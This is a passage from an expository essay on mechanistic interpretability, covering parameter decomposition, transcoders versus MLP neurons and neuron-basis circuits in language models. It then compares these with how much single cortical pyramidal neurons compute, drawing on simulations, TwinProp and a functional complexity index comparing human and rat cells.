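The model that VPD fully decomposed is very small by current standards. Going by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, VPD's importance network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Targeted decomposition avoids much of this computation but only describes how the model processes the chosen inputs. Cao and colleagues worked with a model of 8 billion parameters, but decomposed only one of its matrices.

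The parts also fail under a long enough adversarial search. After 20 steps, the predictions differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2. Removing some combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts therefore changes the output completely. Requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because many inactive parts each add a little noise that normally cancels out. An adversary can remove only the negative noise, which would make harmless parts appear important. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might actually perform, but they have no principled threshold.

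Redundancy is another difficulty. If a network has two mechanisms for the same task, a decomposition may reproduce the network's behaviour with one and miss the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey consider this problem unresolved for full decompositions and possibly worse for targeted ones, where the missing mechanism can end up in the remainder.

It is also uncertain whether a network has a unique set of true parts. Parameter decomposition can recover the known mechanisms of small artificial models. The true mechanisms of language models are not known, so researchers compare runs that start from different random numbers. For VPD's full decomposition, Vigouroux and Sharkey report that the best-matching parts from different runs had average cosines of 0.48 for the writing directions and 0.51 for the reading directions, where 1 would mean identical directions. Their own targeted runs agreed more closely,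 especially on the reading directions. The number of parts in a full decomposition is thus more stable than the parts themselves. Different runs may find different but equally good divisions of the same computation, or each may find only some of the right parts. The cosines alone are not enough to tell which.

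## Whether an account of a unit's outputs is enough

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms inside the weights, and it is expensive. There is a short argument that much of this effort is unnecessary:

1. The rest of the network receives only a unit's output.
2. What the rest of the network does not receive cannot affect it.
3. So a full account of a unit's output is a full account of the unit's role in the network.

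The first premise follows from the wiring rule for what counts as internal to a unit. The second is hard to deny when a network is processing an input. If the argument is wrong, the mistake is in what it means by "a full account" of the output.

The argument is most attractive for a whole layer of neurons, which researchers call an MLP. Later layers receive only the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Because the MLP has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, some differences between patterns of activations may never reach the stream. On this view, the activations are an implementation detail. To explain the MLP, one would divide its vector into features and find out which texts produce each one and which next words it makes more likely. This might not explain why a given neuron was active, but a defender of the argument would accept that, because the neuron affects the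 rest of the network only through the vector.

But the same reasoning applies to an entire model. Its users receive only its predictions, so a full account of those predictions would be a full account of the model's role, and there would be no reason to look inside. In practice nobody has such an account. Researchers know the predictions only for the texts they have tried, and they look inside partly to learn what the model would predict for others.

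### One output, a sample of outputs and the complete function

A single output value is enough to determine what a unit contributes on one input, but very little else. In two of the gated neuron's rows, the activation is 1.76, but the first has g = 2 and u = 1, while the second has g = −1 and u = −6.55. If u rises by 1, the activation doubles to 3.52 in the first row and falls to 1.49 in the second. Later layers receive 1.76 either way, but predicting the effect of a slightly different text requires knowing which case it was.

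Outputs on a sample of data give more information, but units that compute different things can still match on every example. Suppose that one unit outputs x1, the strength of fur in an image, and another outputs x2, the strength of a tail. If every image in the sample has as much fur as tail, the two units give identical outputs. On an image of a fur coat, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Editing the network also distinguishes them, since removing the upstream fur detector silences only the first unit. A larger sample helps only if it includes images, such as fur coats, in which the two features differ.

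A unit's complete input-output function also covers its response to fur coats. If two units have the same complete function, replacing one with the other doesn't change any prediction, so the argument holds as long as the weights stay fixed.

The proviso matters because people edit and retrain networks. The two-branch exclusive-or unit and the program that subtracts and drops the sign have the same complete function, but only the first has a branch to switch off. Training can also give two such units different functions. Suppose one unit computes 2x with a single weight of 2, and another multiplies x by 1 and then by 2. A training step that lowers the single weight by 0.01 would lower the second unit's weight of 1 by 0.02 and its weight of 2 by 0.01, because the output's sensitivity to each weight is proportional to the other weight. The first unit would then compute 1.99x, and the second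 would compute 0.98 × 1.99 × x, or about 1.95x.

It is also unclear how anyone could know the complete function without knowing about the inside. A layer that reads 1,000 numbers has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs even if each number can take only two values, so its outputs can't all be listed. The usual compact description is the formula with its weights, which describes the inside. The weights can also be inferred from the outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) closely reconstructs the weights of isolated gated layers by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. The reconstructed weights can differ from the originals in ways that leave the function the same, and they don't always match to the last stored digit.

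### Transcoders keep the map and replace the inside

Transcoders come closest to putting the argument into practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, credit the method to Dunefsky and colleagues (2024). A transcoder has a long list of features, and each feature i has a reading direction e_i and a writing direction d_i. Given the MLP's input x, the transcoder computes

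z_i = e_i·x + b_i

for every feature, keeps a small number of these values, and outputs

ŷ = Σ z_i d_i + c

where the sum runs over the features it kept, and b_i and c are constants. A TopK transcoder keeps the k largest values. A JumpReLU transcoder keeps every value above a threshold that it learned for that feature. Training adjusts the directions and constants to make ŷ as close as possible to y, the MLP's real output, while few features are active. One transcoder that Google released for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 features per layer, with an average of 47 active at a token in the layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured. The MLP it imitates has 10,240 neurons.

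A sparse autoencoder's features describe one place in the network, but each transcoder feature describes a small part of what the MLP does, which is to add d_i when the residual stream points along e_i. These descriptions are easy to combine. If a feature has the value 3, and its writing direction has an inner product of 0.5 with the reading direction of a feature in a later layer, then, ignoring the rescaling between layers, it adds 1.5 to the later feature's value through the residual stream. Researchers use these connections to build attribution graphs, which are diagrams of a model's reasoning.

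Training compares ŷ with y but doesn't take into account how the MLP's neurons computed y. It also compares them only on a sample of text, so the fur and tail problem can arise even in a transcoder that fits very well.

### Many transcoder features turn out to be neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 publicly available transcoders with the neurons that the transcoders were supposed to replace. The transcoders were for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

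To do so, they needed a single reading direction for each gated neuron, which has two. They recorded the two weighted sums, the gate value g and the "up" value u, in Gemma 3 4B. Strong activations had a positive g, with u positive about as often as negative. (This is compatible with Dam and Gopalakrishnan's finding that most gates are closed at any one token, because closed gates mostly produce weak activations.) When g is large, the activation is close to g·u, and its sensitivity to the input is approximately

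u·w_gate + g·w_in

This direction lies along w_in + w_gate when u is close to g, and along w_in − w_gate when u is close to −g. The average direction over strong activations, measured for 300 neurons in three layers, roughly matched this prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative ones.

These measurements weaken the earlier point that g and u cannot be determined from an activation. If g and u are usually similar in magnitude when a neuron is strongly active, an activation of 9 suggests that both had magnitudes near 3, and the activation has the same sign as u. But an average direction does not show that g and u were similar in magnitude each time, and the approximation fails for weak activations.

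A transcoder feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions each have a cosine similarity with the matching direction of the same neuron that is above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders, a plot of the two cosines shows a separate cluster of these features. The table gives the share of neuron features two-thirds of the way through several models, using a threshold of 0.6.

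| Model | Share of the transcoder's features (%) | Share of feature activations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2 | 59.2 |

Neuron features are a minority of the list and are rare in early layers, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as the others. They do not simply copy their neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts.

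A method that never receives the neurons' activations still recovers many of the neurons. This is plausibly because an MLP's function is a sum of terms, one for each neuron, and a close approximation with few active parts tends to reuse the largest terms. If so, the activations matter even to someone who cares only about the function.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether transcoders respond to small changes in the input as the MLP does. The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix of how much each output number changes for a small change in each input number. In the example with fur and tails, the two units have the Jacobians (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between these Jacobians is 0, even though the units' outputs agree on every image in the sample.

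In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, in the same number as the transcoder's active features, gave an equal or higher cosine. Neurons have an advantage because their terms are part of the MLP's Jacobian. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski also calculated the highest cosine that any matrix of the same rank could achieve, and the active neurons reached most of that value. Having few active features therefore does not fully explain the transcoders' low score.

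Results for the whole model's predictions were more mixed. Using only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B reproduced the MLPs' outputs so badly that the error was larger than the outputs' own variation. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear correction per layer. This brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, but the MLPs' outputs were still much less accurate than with transcoders. Adding further corrections improved the outputs but not the predictions. Some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

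The comparison was not quite even, because the corrections were trained using the model's predictions as well as the MLPs' outputs, while transcoders are usually trained using only the outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues found that their own method's advantage over transcoders disappeared when the objectives were matched. Google's transcoders did better than neurons at practical levels of sparsity on another measure, how much of an attribution graph runs through identified features rather than unexplained error.

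### The same fit with different features

Training transcoders more than once gives the clearest evidence that a good fit to a unit's outputs does not establish how the unit computes them. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then counted the features in one that had a close match in the other.

| Features in the transcoder | Features that recur | Recurring features that are neuron features |
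|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 10,500 |

With a million features, only about one in 45 recurred, for a total of 22,000. Counting each of the layer's neurons twice, once per sign, gives a similar number, 20,480. However, about half of the recurring features were not neuron features.

Many of the non-neuron features had barely changed during training. Their reading directions had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions, compared with about zero for neuron features. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most active features of both kinds had moved away from their starting directions. JumpReLU transcoders also contained many recurring features that matched no neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what these were.

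When a transcoder's reading directions started at neuron directions instead of random ones, training reached the same error faster. The share of its features with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron was 92%, compared with 11% for the transcoder that started from random directions. The two transcoders imitate the MLP about equally well on the training text, but someone who reads their features would get two very different accounts of the MLP.

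### What transcoders find that neurons do not

The remaining features can still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the single feature that best detected each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The text that activated this feature most strongly contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for Google's Gemma transcoder, and in none for neurons. But on 113 broader classification tasks, such as sentiment and toxicity, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature on average in all eight models.

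How interpretable a neuron appears also depends on how strongly it is activated. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts for each of two features and asked which feature a further excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A prompt about the colour red activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons corresponded more cleanly to "red".

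A feature can be easy to interpret even if the model doesn't use it. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents features like the word pairs or whether the transcoder introduces them. Intervening on a feature is a better test of whether the model uses it. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the matching neuron features' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while other features that wrote to the same part of the stream had no strong effect.

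### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether small sets of neurons can account for a behaviour, without using learned features. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". The sentences followed four patterns, some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 more to evaluate the choice.

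A circuit here is the set of neurons with the most influence on the answer. To evaluate one, Arora and colleagues replaced the activation of everything outside it with an average over the dataset. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference between two scores, then

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full is the preference of the intact model and m_none the preference when every component has its average value. If these are 5 and 1, a circuit that gives 4.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula after averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest intact. It should be close to 0, since otherwise the rest of the model can still do the task.

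About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about equally small, which goes against the common belief that neurons are too tangled for this purpose.

Two choices made the difference. The first was to treat the activations inside the MLP as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the stream, and switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinearity applies to each activation separately, which gives individual activations a significance that the output coordinates lack. The second was a better estimate of influence. Their method, RelP, fixes the attention weights and the gates' scaling factors at their values on the current input, which makes the rest of the calculation close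 to linear, and then measures how the answer depends on each neuron. It needs one backward pass through the network, while the method it replaced used ten.

The MLP's output vector contains everything that later layers receive from the MLP, but its individual coordinates describe the MLP's computation poorly. The activations inside the MLP describe it better and take no extra work to obtain. This doesn't refute the argument about outputs, because features learned from the output vector also gave small circuits. But the argument gives no reason to prefer those features to the activations.

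The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They consider even the lists of neurons too long for a person to interpret easily.

They also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons. They picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted these into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. These neurons clearly affect the answer, but they were hand-picked from a larger set, so they illustrate the mechanism without giving a complete account of it.

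### Whether a circuit is the only one

If 200 neurons are enough for a behaviour, a different 200 might be enough too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes an earlier study by Méloux and colleagues (2025) of networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Unlike a researcher who has only outputs, Méloux and colleagues could see every weight, so the open question was which description of a known mechanism to call the explanation.

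Yavuz ran a related test on three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model must first identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. Across the three models, the answer then began with the first step's result, such as "Simba", in 26 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

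Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. Between one and eight neurons were enough to make the model prefer the first-step answer, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

The neurons' effects were nearly additive, which alone can produce separate sufficient subsets, so these 17 cases do not establish that there are two rival mechanisms. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" over "Simba" by 1. If the preference starts at 4, any five neurons reverse it, and many pairs of five-neuron groups do not overlap. If it starts at 7, a reversal takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial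 preference was weak and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.

The groups also worked on rephrased versions of the same question, and subsets that had a strong effect on one phrasing also had a strong effect on another. The groups had little effect on other questions, typically changing the model's initial preference by 9% to 18%, compared with more than 150% on the question for which Yavuz had selected the group. The experiments were small, with at most 11 questions per model, and made changes only at the last word of the prompt.

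In a simpler task, a group of neurons seemed to carry information that it did not. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had to choose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, and zeroing the same group also reduced it on new questions. Zeroing random neurons made no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions also made almost no difference. Their activations were nearly the same for every country, so the group worked much like a bias. The model depended on the group's contribution, but that contribution held no detectable information about which city was correct.

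## How much a single cortical neuron can compute

The artificial units examined so far compute little before they produce an output, but a neuron in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may compute far more before it fires. Nobody can control thousands of inputs to a living cell at once, so most estimates come from detailed simulations, which divide the cell's branches into short pieces and solve equations for the voltage in each. Most of these simulations model pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons, whose signals make other cells more likely to fire.

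### How a branch produces its own spike

A pyramidal cell receives signals at synapses, the contact points on its dendrites. An excitatory synapse releases glutamate, which opens two kinds of receptor and so raises the local voltage. AMPA receptors respond to glutamate at any voltage. NMDA receptors also need the branch to have a raised voltage already, because magnesium ions block them when the cell is at rest. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, the unblocked share of an NMDA receptor's conductance is

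G = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077V)/3.57)

where V is the local voltage in millivolts. At a resting voltage of −75, G is about 0.011. At −40 it is 0.14, and at −20 it is 0.43. If neighbouring synapses have already raised a branch to −40 millivolts, the next synapse to receive a signal therefore has about 13 times the NMDA conductance it would have at rest. This raises the voltage further, which unblocks more receptors. When enough neighbouring synapses are active within some tens of milliseconds, the process sustains itself and the branch produces an NMDA spike.

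Sodium and calcium channels can produce dendritic spikes too. Pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex (layers are numbered from the surface down) have a zone on their long upper dendrite that generates a large, prolonged calcium spike.

A dendritic spike weakens on its way to the soma, where it adds to signals from other branches before the cell fires, so the branch's response is an intermediate step in the neuron's computation.

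### The two-layer model

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, expressed this arrangement as a formula:

y = g(Σ_i α_i s(n_i))

Here n_i is the number of active synapses on branch i, s is an S-shaped function, α_i is the branch's influence on the soma, g is the final nonlinearity and y is the cell's firing rate. The same formula describes a small artificial network in which each branch is a hidden unit.

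Suppose s is 0 for fewer than four active synapses and 1 for four or more, and every α_i is 1. Eight active synapses give a total of 2 if split equally between two branches, 1 if all on one branch, and 0 if spread two each over four branches. A point neuron with equal weights would respond the same way in all three cases.

The formula closely predicted the average firing rate of a detailed simulated pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region next to the cortex. Experiments on cortical pyramidal cells are consistent with the formula, since they found that inputs to the same branch combine in a strongly nonlinear way, while inputs to different branches roughly add. But the formula doesn't predict when each spike occurs, or account for the order in which the synapses were active, which n_i omits.

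### Imitating a cell with a deep network

In a 2021 study, Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to predict a neuron's individual spikes to the millisecond. The study is included in Beniaguev's *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). They simulated a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell with 12 types of ion channel and excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over its dendrites. They activated the synapses at random for more than 200 hours of simulated time, then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's output from the recent spikes at each synapse.

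The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond in which the cell fired than to a random one in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Simulated cell | Imitating network | Input history used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple point neuron | one hidden unit | 80 ms | 0.9973 |
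| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | one hidden layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 0.9913 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | seven layers of 128 channels | 153 ms | 0.9911 |

Beniaguev and his co-authors trained 137 networks of different sizes on the two versions of the layer 5 cell and counted an AUC of at least 0.9910 as a good fit. Only networks with five to eight layers reached it for the cell with NMDA receptors, while one hidden layer was enough for the cell without them. Removing the receptors also removes much of the excitation, so the researchers increased the input to the remaining AMPA receptors until the cell fired at its original average rate, which rules out a lower firing rate as the reason for the drop in depth.

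With NMDA receptors, synapses on the outermost branches of the upper dendrite helped to predict the cell's output. Without them, the imitating network gave these synapses almost no weight, although the cell still had calcium channels and occasionally produced calcium spikes there. The cell was also easier to imitate when its synapses were only on branches near the soma.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers simulated one branch of a mouse pyramidal cell with nine synapses, and a network with four hidden units reproduced the branch's effect on the soma. One unit responded to recent input near the soma and another to recent input far from it. A third responded most strongly to activity that moved from the tip towards the soma. The fourth combined prolonged input at the far end with precisely timed input at the near end. When each of the nine synapses was activated once, in different orders,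 the peak voltage predicted by the network correlated with the simulated peak at 0.99. The two-layer formula would give the same output for all of these orders, because they have the same n_i.

An AUC of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds because spikes are rare. The simple point neuron fires about 0.9 times per second. At the threshold chosen for that cell, the network imitating it wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the milliseconds without one, or about twice per second. Some of these false alarms may fall within a few milliseconds of a real spike, and those errors matter less.

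The seven-layer network was trained on random inputs, but it still predicted the cell's output on harder ones, in which synapses were active only in certain parts of the dendrites or in synchronised waves. Deeper networks did better at this. The seven-layer network had apparently learned much of the cell's general input-output function, not just the statistics of its training data.

### Exclusive-or in human dendrites

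The branch spikes above make strong input more effective, but human dendrites can also make it less effective. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded calcium-dependent spikes in the dendrites of pyramidal cells in living human tissue. The spikes were largest when the input just reached their threshold and became smaller as it increased. They demonstrated exclusive-or only in a simulation based on the recordings, in which either of two input pathways alone produced a dendritic spike but both together suppressed it.

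The simulations of Li and colleagues use the same kind of spike and multiply its current by

K(v) = e^(−(v + 36)/11.7)

where v is the dendrite's voltage when the spike begins. At the threshold of −36 millivolts, K is 1. If other input has already raised the voltage to −24, K is only 0.36. In one example, each pathway had 15 synapses that were active about 20 times per second. Either pathway alone produced dendritic spikes, while the two together held the dendrite at a high voltage where further spikes stayed small. With inputs spread over more synapses, the high voltage spread to the soma and stopped it from firing as well, a condition called depolarization block.

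Exclusive-or works only if the input is spread over time. When all the synapses were active at one instant, the voltage rose briefly and fell before a block could develop, and exclusive-or failed both in the dendrite and at the soma. With irregular input over 900 milliseconds, it succeeded in 18 to 20 of 20 runs in each condition that Li and colleagues repeated. It also worked in three cells of different shapes.

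Spreading the signals out seems to matter in its own right. Most of the irregular inputs also contained many more signals than the single volley, which could make the comparison misleading. But the dendrite also computed exclusive-or when each synapse was active only about once per second, and so received about one signal per run, as in the volley. Li and colleagues did not simulate a series of volleys, which might hold the voltage up for long enough.

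The required number of synapses also depends on how active they are. With 140 active synapses, the soma kept firing when each synapse received 10 signals per second but went silent when each received 40. A living cell would have to keep each pathway strong enough to trigger firing but not so strong that it blocks firing, while the cell's other inputs vary. The simulations leave out inhibitory synapses, which could shift both limits.

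Both pathways can end on the same branch, because a branch whose response rises and then falls as input increases can compute exclusive-or. The branch's response is still an inner stage, because the soma applies its own nonlinearity to it.

There is some direct evidence for a related ability in living cells. Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected* describes an experiment in which researchers used lasers to release glutamate at chosen places on individual neurons. The cells had to respond only when inputs representing shapes were combined with inputs representing colours. A point neuron cannot do this. Suppose there are two shapes, A and B, and two colours, C and D. The cell should fire for A with C and for B with D, but not for A with B or for C with D. The first two pairs contain the same four inputs as the last two, so their weighted sums add up to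 the same total. The first two sums therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the last two are both below it. A neuron can do the task if its branches respond more strongly to certain combinations. Unlike exclusive-or, the task does not require a response that falls as input grows.

### Training a simulated neuron

A network trained to imitate a cell shows how complicated the cell's response is, but not whether the cell can do anything useful with that complexity. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) addresses this by using a method called TwinProp to train a simulated rat layer 5 cell to perform tasks.

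Training requires knowing how a small change to each synapse would affect the output. This is hard to calculate from the thousands of coupled equations in a detailed cell model, but easy for an artificial network. TwinProp therefore uses a deep network that imitates the cell, called its "digital twin". It feeds the task's inputs to the twin, compares the output with the right answer, and works backwards to find how each synapse's strength and position should change. TwinProp then copies the resulting synapses into the detailed cell model. In Beniaguev's earlier work, such a network also ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it replaced.

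With suitable synapses, the cell classified images and sounds much more accurately than a perceptron (a simple threshold neuron) or a simple spiking point neuron. It also solved exclusive-or, 10-bit parity and random Boolean tasks, which assign a yes or no to each input pattern at random.

In 10-bit parity, the cell has to detect whether an odd number of ten inputs is on. Changing any one input changes the answer, which makes the task very hard for a threshold neuron. Such a neuron can classify at most 638 of the 1,024 patterns correctly, or about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. It can reach 638 by firing whenever at least five inputs are on.

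Removing the NMDA receptors or other voltage-dependent mechanisms, or collapsing the branches, made the cell much worse at its tasks. This is good evidence that its abilities come from its inner stages and not just from its thousands of adjustable synapses.

An ordinary network can compute 10-bit parity with one hidden layer of ten threshold units, so a cortical neuron's performance on this task is not evidence that the cell is equivalent to a seven-layer network. In the ordinary network, the first hidden unit fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. A perceptron and a point neuron have no hidden layer, so beating them shows that the cell has an advantage over one simple unit, but not how many simple units it could replace.

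TwinProp also does not explain how a living cell would find the right synapses, because it uses the correct answers and a complete mathematical copy of the cell. In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) come closer to an explanation by deriving a learning rule from the physics of how voltage spreads through dendrites. Their simulated neurons changed only the strengths of their synapses, yet learned tasks that usually require a network. The simulations do not show whether real synapses follow such a rule.

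### Comparing human and rat neurons

Imitation can also be used to compare cells. Instead of looking for the smallest network that imitates a cell well, one can train the same network on every cell and measure how badly it does. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, did this for 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. (PNAS published the study in 2026 under a different title.) They used a network with three layers of 128 units and converted its AUC into a functional complexity index:

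FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(100)

The index is log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC))/2, so an AUC of 0.999 gives 0, 0.99 gives 0.5, and 0.90 gives 1. Each tenfold increase in 1 − AUC adds 0.5.

The human cells had an average index of 0.3803 and the rat cells 0.2244. The individual scores in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the public release of the trained networks, do not overlap: the human cells range from 0.31 to 0.43 and the rat cells from 0.19 to 0.25. Averaging them by layer, with three cells of each species per layer, gives the following:

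| Cortical layer | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.210 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.378 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.374 |
| 6 | 0.214 | 0.347 |

The logarithm makes the gap between the two species look larger than it does in the AUCs themselves. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells, which means the network ranks the wrong millisecond higher in about six of every 1,000 comparisons for a human cell and three for a rat cell. Human cells are harder to imitate, but the same three-layer network imitates both well.

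Differences between layers are less certain than the difference between species. The researchers trained the network three times on each cell and reported the lowest index. One rat layer 5 cell scored 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31 in its three runs, a spread wider than the average gap between rat layers 5 and 2/3.

To explain the scores, Aizenbud and colleagues measured 58 features of each cell's shape. The total surface area of the dendrites accounted for 74% of the variation in the index, and adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81%. The number of such branches accounted for only 29%. They also report that 23 features explain all of the variation, but this isn't evidence about neurons, because 23 features and a constant can generally fit any set of scores for 24 cells exactly.

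The cells' shape explained only part of the difference. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, human cells still scored higher on average, but by less. The rest of the difference came from the human synapses, which in these models have more NMDA conductance and depend more steeply on voltage than rat synapses. (In the formula for G, the number that multiplies V is larger for human synapses. The 0.077 given earlier comes from a model of human cells.) Two earlier studies support these differences between synapses, but Aizenbud and colleagues also cite one that disagrees. If human and rat synapses are more alike than the models assume, the gap between the species is smaller too.

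### What imitation difficulty measures

The index depends on the cell model, the network that imitates it and the set of inputs, so changing any of these can change the index even if the living cell stays the same.

The choice of network matters because a simple function can still be hard for a particular kind of network to imitate. A gated neuron without its nonlinearity can multiply two numbers in a single operation, but a network of rectifiers has to approximate the product with many linear pieces. Similarly, a high index may mean that convolutional layers are poorly suited to imitating a dendrite. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, notes that too few or too many layers would compress the differences between cells, so the researchers chose three as a middle ground. The order of the species seems more stable than the scores. In *Biophysical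 and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a human cell was harder to imitate than a rat cell at every network depth tested, though the comparison used only one cell of each species.

The depth of five to eight layers is not absolute either. Beniaguev describes it as an upper bound, because a smaller network might exist that training did not find, and the search covered only two families of networks. In the later study, three-layer networks for all 24 cells, including the human ones, had AUCs above 0.9910, a level that took at least five layers in 2021. The cells and test inputs differ, so the AUCs are not strictly comparable, but the range of five to eight layers evidently describes only one simulated cell under one set of conditions.

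Differences between the biophysical models probably explain part of the discrepancy. The 2021 cell had active ion channels in its dendrites, whereas the files released with the index label all 24 models as having passive dendrites. Their branches can still produce NMDA spikes, but not the calcium-dependent spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded in human cells, so the index leaves out the mechanism behind the human exclusive-or result. Adding it might widen the gap between the species, but nobody can tell from these scores.

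Random input signals spread over the whole cell produce some combinations that a living cell may never receive, and may miss organised patterns that it receives all the time. A cell could therefore score high because of how it behaves in conditions that never occur.

A cell can also be hard to predict without computing anything useful. If a cell ignored its inputs and fired at random, no network could predict it, so the AUC would be 0.5 and the index would be log₁₀(500)/2, or about 1.35, far above any human neuron. The simulated cells do not fire at random, so randomness does not explain their index values. But it would be a problem for an index computed from recordings of living cells, where unrecorded inputs and noise would also make prediction harder.

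An older index avoids some of these problems by counting inner stages directly. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018) proposed using the largest number of NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once without their affecting one another. This doesn't require a network that imitates the cell, but it still depends on the cell model and the amount of background input. The count is deliberately strict, because branches that interfere when active together may still act separately at different times. By this measure, too, human layer 2/3 cells have more independent subunits than rodent cells.

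*The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (Steigman, 2026), a university press release about the newer index, goes well beyond what the study measured. It describes human neurons as more complex than those of "other mammals", but the study compared humans only with rats. It also gives telling cats from dogs as an example of what human neurons can compute. The index does not involve any such task, and the cell that TwinProp trains to classify images is a rat's. A difference between species in a single-cell score also does not come close to explaining human intelligence, which depends on how the cells are connected and what they learn.

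### What a cell could compute and what it does compute

Even a perfect simulation would show only what a cell can do with some arrangement of inputs. Its behaviour in the brain depends on the synapses it actually has and the signals that reach them. Beniaguev cites evidence that about 90% of a cortical neuron's excitatory synapses have a negligible effect at the soma. Unless the strong synapses lie close together, a cell that relies on about a tenth of its synapses may rarely receive enough neighbouring inputs to use its branches as TwinProp does.

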